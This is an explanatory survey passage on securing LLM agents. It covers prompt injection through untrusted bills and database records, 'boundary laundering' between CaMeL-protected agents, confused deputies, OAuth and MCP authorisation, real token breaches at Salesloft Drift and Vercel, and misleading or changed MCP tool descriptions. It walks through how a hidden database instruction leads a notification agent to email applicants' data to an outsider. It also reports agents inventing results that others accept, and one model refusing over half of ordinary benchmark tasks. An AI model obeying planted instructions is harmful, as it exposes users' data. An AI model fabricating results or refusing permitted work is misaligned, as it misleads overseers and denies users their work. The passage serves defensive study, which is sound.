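A user may ask an agent to read a bill and pay it by following the instructions in it. The bill is labelled untrusted, but the agent has to follow it to do the task. If an attacker replaces the bill with a false one, the label stays the same, because it records where the text came from, not whether the debt is real.

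A strict policy refuses both bills. FIDES blocked many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason, and Costa and colleagues count those failures as intended behaviour. Randori can endorse the file and pay the bill, which makes the agent more useful but also led to Randori's two failures. CaMeL's stated scope excludes this case, and Garby and colleagues call it a general limit of information-flow defences.

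The designers can at least limit how much of the document the agent acts on. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes checking every important field of a tool call separately. Trusted code can approve a value from an untrusted text for one field only. For instance, a log from a failed software test may supply the name of the file to repair, but it can't determine which tool the agent uses or whether the repair is approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no untrusted text got past these checks, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

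For the bill, a check like this could confirm that the payee is on the company's list of suppliers, but not that the company owes the money. Confirming that requires a person or a separate record, such as a purchase order.

### Why protected agents don't make a protected system

Companies often divide work between several agents. One agent receives the user's request and calls specialised agents as if they were tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that such a system can be unsafe even when CaMeL protects every agent in it.

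In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarise them, and asks a notification agent to send the result. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. It doesn't affect the plans of the database agent or the coordinating agent, because neither planning model reads the records. But the coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to the notification agent:

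```
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treats the hidden instruction as trusted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The records were untrusted in the first two agents but became trusted at the handover, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "boundary laundering".

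The team proved that if a system lets agents call other agents as tools, and has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that the agents are reasonably flexible, for example that an agent can read something and then base a request to another agent on it.

The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two:

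```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the given text to Julie via Slack.",
    variables={"text": summary})
```

The receiving agent's planning model receives only the message, though its program can fetch the summary while it runs. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so a planning model can't mix the message and the summary by mistake. The summary keeps its tags, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies as the sender.

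Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each workplace's tools between several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents involved boundary laundering.

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. The attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often against the unprotected agents. None of the 949 attacks per model succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but its true rate for this kind of attack could still be as high as about 0.4%.

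The protection made the agents less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed when there were no attacks, on the divided AgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a test about industrial equipment.

| Model | AgentDojo: no CaMeL | Each agent alone | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Each agent alone | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
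| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the AgentDojo tasks even without an attack, perhaps because they resemble a well-known security test. It completed 91.1% of the 45 tasks it didn't refuse without CaMeL, and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL.

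The team describes the drop in completed tasks from separate protection to multi-CaMeL as modest. This is fair for the two strongest models, but GPT-4.1 lost about a third of the AgentDojo tasks it could complete under separate protection. Most failures happened because the agent discovered too late that it needed another step, as with other fixed plans.

The team also ran all its tests without security policies, so the results show that untrusted text couldn't add actions, but not whether it could change the values in permitted ones. They also leave out the effect of policy checks, which nearly halved CaMeL's usefulness in the banking reruns. A company that needs both protections should expect fewer completed tasks than the table shows.

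Multi-CaMeL works only where every agent has a single agent above it and all messages pass between the two. Agents that write to a shared memory or talk to each other as equals would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's incomplete tracking of conditions, so the interpreter might sometimes accept a message that depends on untrusted data. Santos-Grueiro takes a simpler and more pessimistic approach, treating any message from another agent as something an attacker could have written.

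### Errors that spread without an attacker

In some failures on AssetOpsBench, one agent passed its mistake to another. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one. The agent above it had written its program in advance and carried on with the wrong data.

The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a larger failure in a hypothetical scenario. Separate agents plan the work, retrieve information and carry out actions, and they hand tasks to each other without much checking. A small coordination flaw makes them replan repeatedly and pass on unclear tasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it fail, some agents invent results, and the agents that receive those results accept them as true.

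Nobody has attacked the system up to this point. Then one agent, relying on bad information, picks an outside tool that is malicious or badly configured. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system and takes over another agent. Because the agents trust each other's messages, false information spreads further and the attacker reaches private data. The agencies don't claim that this exact sequence has happened, but each step follows plausibly from the one before.

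Labels would help mainly at the end of this scenario, when the tool's output arrives from an untrusted source. They do little about invented results. If an agent reads only trusted records but misreads them, its false statement still gets a trusted label. In one of Microsoft's tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its size alone, without opening the hidden subject line, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because everything the agent had read was trusted.

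Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake can cause anything a user's request can. The joint guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions, strict controls on each handover, and a shared log of all messages between agents. It also recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, so that the next agent or a person can look up the original record.

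The agencies recommend having several agents approve riskier actions, which works best if each agent checks the facts independently. If the retrieval agent has supplied the wrong customer's address, three other agents that read its answer may all approve the change.

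## Whose authority the agent uses: identity, delegation and credentials

When the shop's agent sends a request to save a new address in the customer database, the database receives only the request and a credential, which is data such as a password or key that proves who sent it. The database accepts or rejects the change based on whose credential the agent presents and what that credential allows.

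Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. Authorisation means deciding whether that requester may do what it asks. Delegation means that one party lets another act for it with some or all of its rights. The shop's employee authenticates by logging in, and the database authorises the employee to change addresses. The employee delegates some of that authority to the agent by telling it to handle ticket 4417.

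### The confused deputy

A trusted program usually becomes a confused deputy because the system checks the program's rights instead of the requester's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can therefore write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

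In the agencies' procurement scenario, an outsider gains the agent's power to approve payments by compromising a low-risk tool and using it to send the agent carefully written requests. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent, and other agents had come to trust its output. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

The tool seemed low-risk because it couldn't approve payments, but it could influence an agent that was able to approve them. A company that ranks tools only by their own access would probably have reviewed this one last. The attacker would have gained much less if the agent could only propose payments, or if each approval had required a named manager's authority.

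Checking the requester's rights would stop the employee who wanted the logs deleted, but not the thief who wrote ticket 4417. The thief's text reaches the agent through a support employee who is allowed to change addresses, so the check passes. The shop also has to limit how much of the employee's authority the agent receives.

### Three ways to give an agent access

In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts through the user's logged-in session. It can then never do more than the user could, but most people's accounts allow far more than any one task needs.

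Many companies instead create a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and send every employee's requests through it. The account needs enough access to serve all of them, so it often has more rights than any one employee. The application must then work out what each employee may see. The agencies warn about a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

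In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and acts for a named user with narrowed rights. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also want to link agents to specific users. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may ever take, and *T* the set granted for this task, the agent may take only the actions in

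*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose the employee may change addresses and issue refunds, the agent may read tickets and change addresses, and the grant for ticket 4417 covers one customer's record. The agent can then change that customer's address, but it can't issue a refund or edit anyone else's record.

| Arrangement | What an attacker gains | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full session | Everything the user can do, until the session ends | The user's name, often with no sign that an agent acted |
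| A shared service account | Everything the account can do, possibly for every customer | The account's name, but not which employee asked, unless the application records it separately |
| The agent's own identity with narrowed rights | Only what the task's grant covers, until it expires | The agent, the user it acted for and, if the application records it, the task |

The third arrangement protects the shop only if the limits match the task. Even then, if the thief writes from the customer's hijacked account, the grant for ticket 4417 covers the record the thief wants to change. The log would record that the support agent changed the address on the employee's behalf, but investigators would have to read the ticket to find out why.

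Delegation gets harder to control when agents pass work to each other. The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and let them delegate without approval only if the grant expires and the system records the chain of grants. They also recommend a registry of trusted agents, so that services can refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

### How an agent gets a token and how a server checks it

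OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The application receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with its requests. The token has scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read".

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision of MCP, builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. At the shop, the agent's client needs a token for the MCP server that connects to the customer database. A separate authorisation server issues the tokens, in these steps:

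1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and tells the client where to find its authorisation details. It should also name the scopes the client needs.
2. The client uses these details to find the authorisation server. It then identifies itself, for example with the address of a web page that describes it.
3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser. Its request contains a scrambled version of the secret, the scopes it wants, and the address of the MCP server where it will use the token.
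4. The employee logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server returns a temporary code through the browser. It should also return its own identity, which the client compares with the one it recorded earlier.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this. The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the employee again.
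6. The client sends the access token with every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired, is meant for this server and has the necessary scopes. An invalid or expired token produces error 401, and missing scopes produce error 403.

If each server checks that a token was issued for it, a token for the ticket system can't be used to open the customer database. For the same reason, an MCP server must not pass the client's token on to another system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that passing tokens on can make the audit trail unreliable, because the next system's logs may show an identity other than that of the server that sent the request.

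The July revision turned lessons from failures like these into firm requirements, according to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026). One concerns a narrower kind of confused deputy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service might not ask for approval again when a different client connects. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each new client.

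MCP doesn't require authorisation, and servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output get their credentials from the local environment instead. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't set a maximum lifetime. A refresh token can extend access long after the first access token expires. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's computer, the authorisation server must replace refresh tokens regularly.

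The main MCP specification also doesn't define how an employee's identity should carry over when the MCP server calls a further system for them, which requires a separate token. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), reported in May that developers had asked for a standard way to exchange one token for another on a user's behalf, and that companies were improvising in the meantime. MCP's optional extensions can add authorisation methods, so a company may not have to design its own.

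### Why one check at start-up is not enough

In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, the system stores the broad permissions that the company granted at start-up and keeps reusing them. So after an attacker takes over the scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time.

A check at start-up can establish that the agent may use the customer database, but not that it may change a particular customer's address hours later. By then, the employee it acts for may have moved to another department, or a colleague may have closed the ticket. The security team may also have discovered that a component was compromised and withdrawn its permissions, but a system that relies on the start-up check would still apply the old ones. If the system checks every call, the withdrawal takes effect on the next call.

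The agencies recommend a central service that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. For high-impact actions, they also want just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. MCP requires a token in every request, but the token records permission granted earlier. If a server checks only that a one-hour token is genuine and unexpired, it may accept the token for almost an hour after someone has withdrawn that permission. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay. Looking up the current permission on each call removes most of it, but adds work and makes the agent depend on another service.

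The server also needs its own rules, because a scope that permits address changes usually doesn't specify which customers it covers. The Model Context Protocol lists relying only on a token's scopes as a common mistake. Tool design separately determines what a tool allows once the agent has called it.

Checking each call might not have protected the company in the scenario. If the company's current rules still gave the component broad access, every check would have passed until somebody noticed the attack. The company needed to narrow the access as well as check it more often.

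### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens, many companies' records

Many companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for websites, had connected it to their Salesforce customer records. Its supplier, Salesloft, stored the tokens for these connections in its own cloud. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that these customers had extended their trust boundary into that cloud, although most probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

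According to findings by the security firm Mandiant, published in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, including support cases and account records, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

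Drift's tokens worked for anyone who had them, so the attacker didn't need to mislead a model. Salesforce's logs recorded the attacker's activity under Drift's connection, so the name in the log didn't reveal the theft. But Drift normally connected from a known set of network addresses, and Salesloft told customers to investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. If customers had accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses, they would probably have blocked much of the theft.

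Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift access and refresh tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft believed the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. Customers who had connected other services to Drift with their own API keys, which are fixed codes that identify a program, had to revoke those keys themselves.

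### Vercel and Context.ai: one employee's "Allow All"

Context.ai offered a consumer product whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026, the company discovered that an intruder had entered its cloud environment. It hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. It did not learn until April that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

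One of those tokens gave access to the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach their Vercel account. From there, the attacker entered Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that some customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they can contain passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately, and warned that deleting a project wasn't enough because the stolen keys might still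 give access to other systems. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

Checking which service a token was meant for wouldn't have stopped either attack, since the attackers used the tokens at the services that issued them. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less if the attackers also had refresh tokens. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in both cases, though the public notices don't show how much access each product needed. Vercel could also have prevented employees from connecting unapproved applications to their work accounts. Both thefts began in a supplier's systems, so a company has to consider both where the supplier keeps the tokens and what the agent does with them.

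### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST hasn't yet published a finished reference design for agent identity. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. The standards under consideration include OAuth and SPIFFE, a system that gives running software its own cryptographic identity. The project would begin with agents inside companies and address agents from untrusted outside sources later.

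In the paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how companies can connect that action to a human's approval. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user entitled to see each source might not be entitled to see the combined answer. In the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned.

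In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise US government agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The advice covers tokens in general, so it is relevant to agents too. NIST staff have also written about agents on its blog, including in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

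### When nobody knows the task in advance

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task needs. This is hard to do for agents, which companies use because they can't predict every step. If the shop grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping, so the shop may grant everything the agent might ever need. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions may not be fully predictable.

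The shop can still limit which records the agent can reach without predicting the agent's steps. The ticket system records which account sent ticket 4417, so when the employee opens it, the shop can issue a token that covers only that account and expires when the ticket closes. The joint guidance recommends this kind of limit, with access to specific resources for a fixed time and credentials that expire when the job ends.

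An agent may need permissions that nobody foresaw, so MCP lets it request more as it works. The agent starts with a small set of low-risk scopes, such as reading tickets. If it tries to change an address, the server returns a 403 error that identifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, and if the employee approves, the client retries the call. The server should log each request so that the shop has a record of when the agent gained access and why.

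The agent's access can still grow too broad over a long session. When a client asks for a new scope, MCP advises it to request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that reads tickets in the morning, changes an address at noon and issues a refund in the afternoon may have all three permissions by evening. The joint guidance recommends revoking elevated rights as soon as each sub-task ends. The shop could do this by issuing a new, minimal token for each ticket, but this would require more approvals.

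Approvals also depend on the employee's attention. A misled agent trying to issue a refund triggers the same approval request as an agent with a good reason, and a busy employee may approve both. If the server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client can't determine which ones are necessary. Under MCP, the authorisation server and the user decide which scopes to grant, but the Vercel employee's "Allow All" shows that this can go badly wrong.

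An agent that works overnight has no user to ask, so its operator must set its rights in advance or let it stop when it needs a right it doesn't have. Setting rights in advance is hardest for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why parcels have gone missing across a region. Nobody can list the relevant customers beforehand, so the agent may need to read many records. It doesn't need permission to change them, and the operator can grant that separately once the agent has found what needs correcting.

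## Narrowing what tools can do, and checking tools made by others

A valid token lets the shop's agent call a tool, but the tool's code determines what the call can do. Suppose the shop has two agents, each allowed to call one database tool. The first agent's tool accepts any SQL query, while the second's accepts a customer number and returns that customer's last order. Both agents pass the same authorisation check, but a thief who misleads the first could copy or delete the whole customer table, whereas misleading the second reveals only what one person bought.

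### General tools and narrow tools

The table shows the worst a misled agent could do with a single call, assuming the database account behind the tools can read and change every record.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | Worst result of one call |
|---|---|---|
| Run any SQL query | The query | Every record copied, changed or deleted |
| Send any web request | An address and some content | Everything in the context window sent to a stranger |
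| Look up a customer's last order | A customer number | One order revealed |
| Change a delivery address | A customer number and an address | One customer's parcels redirected |

Developers like general tools because one replaces dozens of narrow ones, and the agent can use it for requests nobody foresaw. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026, and counted 687 tools on them that could run operating-system commands without any access controls. Such a tool lets the caller do almost anything the server's account can do.

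A narrow tool can still do a lot of harm if an agent calls it repeatedly. An agent that tries one customer number after another could eventually collect every customer's last order. If the token for ticket 4417 covers only one account, the server can refuse lookups for any other customer. Otherwise, the shop has to limit how many lookups the agent can make.

### Checks in ordinary code

An allowlist names the tools an agent may call, and the application refuses all others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as tools, and checking regularly that they are still secure. The shop could keep a separate list for each kind of task, so that an agent changing an address has no refund tool. MCP also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's token permits. If the token doesn't permit refunds, the model never receives the refund tool's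 description. The server must still refuse any refund call made with that token.

Typed arguments limit what the agent can put into a call. The schema for a refund tool might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 50 },
    "reason":   { "enum": ["late", "damaged", "lost"] }
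  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Ordinary code compares each call with the schema and rejects a refund of €500, however persuasive the ticket was. The schema's last line makes the code reject any argument the developer didn't define. Since July 2026, MCP schemas have also been able to contain conditions, so the shop could require a photo reference when the reason is "damaged". But checking a call against the schema doesn't establish that the order exists or that the parcel was late.

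Separate tools for reading and writing let the application treat the two differently. If one "customer" tool did both, the shop would have to require approval for both harmless lookups and address changes, or for neither. The joint guidance applies the same idea to whole agents, with separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

MCP requires servers to limit how often clients can call their tools. For payments such as refunds, the shop needs to limit both the size and the number. If each refund is at most €50 and the tool allows 20 refunds a day, a misled agent can cost the shop at most €1,000 a day. A limit on size alone would let the agent pay out €50 again and again. The server also has to count refunds across all sessions, or the agent could get around the daily limit by starting a new session.

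The receiving system should enforce the remaining business rules because it holds the data needed to check them. For example, the payment system records whether the customer paid for the order and whether the shop has already refunded it. Rules enforced there apply to employees, agents and other programs. A tool that wrote directly to the database tables would bypass them. Microsoft's *Application design for AI workloads on Azure* therefore advises developers not to let AI code access data stores directly. Every request should go through an interface that checks authorisation and passes on the user's identity.

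### Typed action contracts

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) combine several of these checks in a "typed action contract". The developers of a business application write one contract for each action the agent may take, such as creating a client record. Each contract contains a description for the model, a schema for the arguments, a rule about who may take the action, a validation function, and the code that carries out the action. The validation and authorisation rules are the same ones the application already applies when employees fill in its forms.

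A request goes through these steps:

1. The system works out which actions the current user may take, and shows the model only those. If a permission check fails with an error, the system leaves the action out.
2. The model chooses an action and fills in its arguments.
3. The system checks the user's permission again, then looks for missing or invalid arguments. If it finds any, it names them, and the model can correct the call or ask the user.
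4. For sensitive actions or tasks with several steps, the system shows the user the planned actions and waits for approval.
5. The application carries out the action through its own services, which apply their usual checks.

If a user asks the agent to update John's phone number and there are three clients named John, the contract makes the system list all three and ask which one the user means. This would prevent the accidental mix-up of two customers in ticket 4417. It doesn't stop the thief, whose request names the right customer and gives a valid address. The contract also accepts a client number instead of a name, so if the model supplied the wrong number, the system presumably wouldn't ask.

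Sohail and Haider tested the design on a separate copy of a customer management application already in use, with invented data. They wrote 25 scenarios, most of them meant to provoke a mistake, and ran each one first with all the checks on, then with permission filtering, validation and approval switched off. The application's own server checks stayed on throughout. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, partly because it was cheap and not very capable.

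| Result | Three checks off | All checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 17 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Harmful changes | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous names that led to a question | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 0 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 4.5 seconds | About 6 seconds |

In both harmful changes, the agent picked the wrong record. The server accepted the changes because the user had permission, the data was well formed, and the record was in the right workspace. It caught three other attempts at actions the user wasn't allowed to take.

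The agent completed more tasks with the checks on, which Sohail and Haider hadn't expected and credit to the error messages. When a new client's email and phone number were missing, the error message named both fields and the agent asked for them. With the checks off, the agent got only a general failure message and guessed twice before succeeding. But seven of the eight tasks that failed without the checks involved ambiguous names or several steps. The agent had sent the steps in quick succession, so the way this system handles rapid calls may have caused some of those failures.

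The evidence is limited. Each scenario ran once per setting, and a system that made no harmful changes in 25 runs could still make them in up to about 11% of runs. The three checks were turned off together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. None of the scenarios involved hidden instructions. Sohail and Haider also report that their system is 13.5 times faster than manual work, but they took the manual times from industry benchmarks rather than measuring them.

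These numbers understate how reliable permission filtering is, because it runs in ordinary code and doesn't depend on the model. But developers still have to write the contracts correctly. One contract lacked default values for some fields and caused five validation failures in a row before someone corrected it. A contract with a missing permission rule could instead allow access that should be blocked.

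### What a gateway can enforce

A company with many agents can put some of these checks in a gateway, a program that tool calls pass through before reaching the servers, instead of repeating them in every connector. According to Microsoft, a gateway can verify the caller, pass on the user's identity, set quotas for each user or application, filter requests and responses, and reject oversized requests.

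The July revision of MCP makes this easier by requiring each call to a remote server to carry the tool's name in a header, a labelled line that comes before the main message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can then count or block refund calls without opening the message. The server rejects any call whose header and message disagree, so an agent can't get a refund past the gateway by labelling it as a lookup.

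A gateway that inspects network traffic may miss tools that run on an employee's own computer. The traffic also shows what the agent called but not why. In an example from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of a ticket, and the agent reads secret access keys and sends a web request. Each call could be normal in another task, so the problem is apparent only when the calls are compared with the user's original request.

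The team, mostly from Uber, therefore installed software on employees' computers that collects the users' requests and the agents' reasoning along with the tool calls. In a test with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, their detection system caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The software collects data only once an hour, so Uber uses separate checks to block leaked credentials immediately.

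### Why "read-only" is only a claim

An MCP server can attach hints to each tool that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with outside systems. If a tool has no hints, the client should assume that it can make destructive changes, that repeating a call can cause harm, and that it interacts with outside systems.

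The tool's author sets the read-only hint to true or false in the tool's definition, and the protocol doesn't check it against the code. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers acknowledge that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An honest author can also forget to update the hint after adding a feature that writes data.

MCP's designers argued from the start about whether clients could rely on servers' hints about their tools. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The specification keeps the hints but requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any installed server, so a false hint from a newly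 installed one might be enough to switch off the approval prompt.

The hints are useful when the shop wrote the server itself. The application can then run lookups automatically and ask for approval before a deletion. To guarantee that a tool can't change the database, even if its definition is wrong, the shop can connect the server to the database through a read-only account. The tool could still leak data if it can make web requests.

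### Descriptions that don't match the code

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, without seeing their code. The joint guidance warns that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It recommends a standard format without persuasive language, but a plain description can also be wrong.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often this happens. Let *F* be what a tool does and *E* its side effects, such as saving a file or sending data elsewhere. A description is inconsistent with the code if

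*F*(description) ≠ *F*(code)  or  *E*(code) ⊈ *E*(description)

The second part means that the code has at least one side effect the description omits. For example, a weather tool might also store every city the user asks about and send it to an analytics service.

The team collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python. For each tool, a program gathered the relevant code, and a language model compared it with the tool's description. The program queried the model twice, once on whether the two were consistent and once on whether they were inconsistent, because the wording of the question affected the answer. If the answers conflicted, a third query decided the result.

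Of the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, 1,907, or about 11%, had descriptions that did not match their code. These tools came from 35% of the servers. The most common fault, in 35% of the cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects made up another 25%. One tool was described as giving weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

The true share may be somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, about 13% have misleading descriptions. They didn't try to determine how many of these descriptions were meant to deceive, and outdated documentation could explain many of them. An agent that relies on a wrong description will make the same mistake whether or not the error was deliberate.

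### Look-alike names and changes after approval

Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one, which the joint guidance calls squatting. MCP doesn't prevent this. Its specification calls for tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves can have the same name. The specification advises clients to distinguish the tools by adding a server identifier, but the client has to choose that identifier itself.

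Public registries, which list servers for others to install, give limited protection. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that anyone can publish a server on them and that they lack effective security checks. An attacker can therefore imitate a well-known server or take over a harmless one.

A server can also change after a company has approved it. Security researchers call the malicious version of this a rug pull. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for changes in all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version:

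- 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions.
- 40.6% had made a "silent" change, meaning that the server kept its identifiers but rewrote its description or moved to another host.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server.

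Most of these changes may be harmless. A corrected description counts as a silent change, and a developer who switches hosting companies gets a new address. Kraishan didn't run or contact the servers, so the census shows how easily a malicious change could go unnoticed, not how many have occurred. It also misses some changes because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A server could add a tool that deletes records, and its registry entry would stay the same.

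Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security finding in their code. This doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses, because servers with many versions may simply have more code for a scanner to flag.

### Registries, pinned versions and reviews

The joint guidance recommends that companies keep their own registry of trusted components and confirm that each one comes from a trusted source. A registry that recorded only names would miss all 370 address changes that Kraishan found. Companies also need to record each component's address and have their software refuse to connect if the address changes.

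Pinning a server means running only the exact version the company approved. This works well for a server on the company's own computers, as long as the company also pins the other packages the server uses. A remote server runs on its supplier's machines, so the company can't pin its code, but it can save a copy of the server's tool names, descriptions and schemas and block the server when any of them changes. MCP servers are supposed to announce changes to their tool lists, but a malicious one may not, so the client has to make the comparison itself. The comparison won't detect a change in what a tool does if its name, description and schema stay the same.

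Pinned software also keeps its old security flaws. The joint guidance recommends that third-party components be both up to date and verified, so each update requires another review. A company with dozens of servers may fall behind on updates or reviews.

Automated reviews miss many problems. Shi and colleagues ran two scanners designed for MCP on 197 tools whose descriptions they had confirmed as misleading. Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Both scanners are mainly meant to detect other risks, but a company might reasonably assume from a clean result that a tool matches its description. Scanners also raise false alarms. When Kraishan checked 294 findings from the census's own scanner by hand, only 56% were real. In one serious class, in which attackers could run their own commands, 17% were real.

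A server's popularity is a poor substitute for reviewing it. Kraishan found that servers with more GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, were only slightly less likely to have serious findings. Outsiders could not review the source code of 2,548 of the listed servers because the links to it no longer worked.

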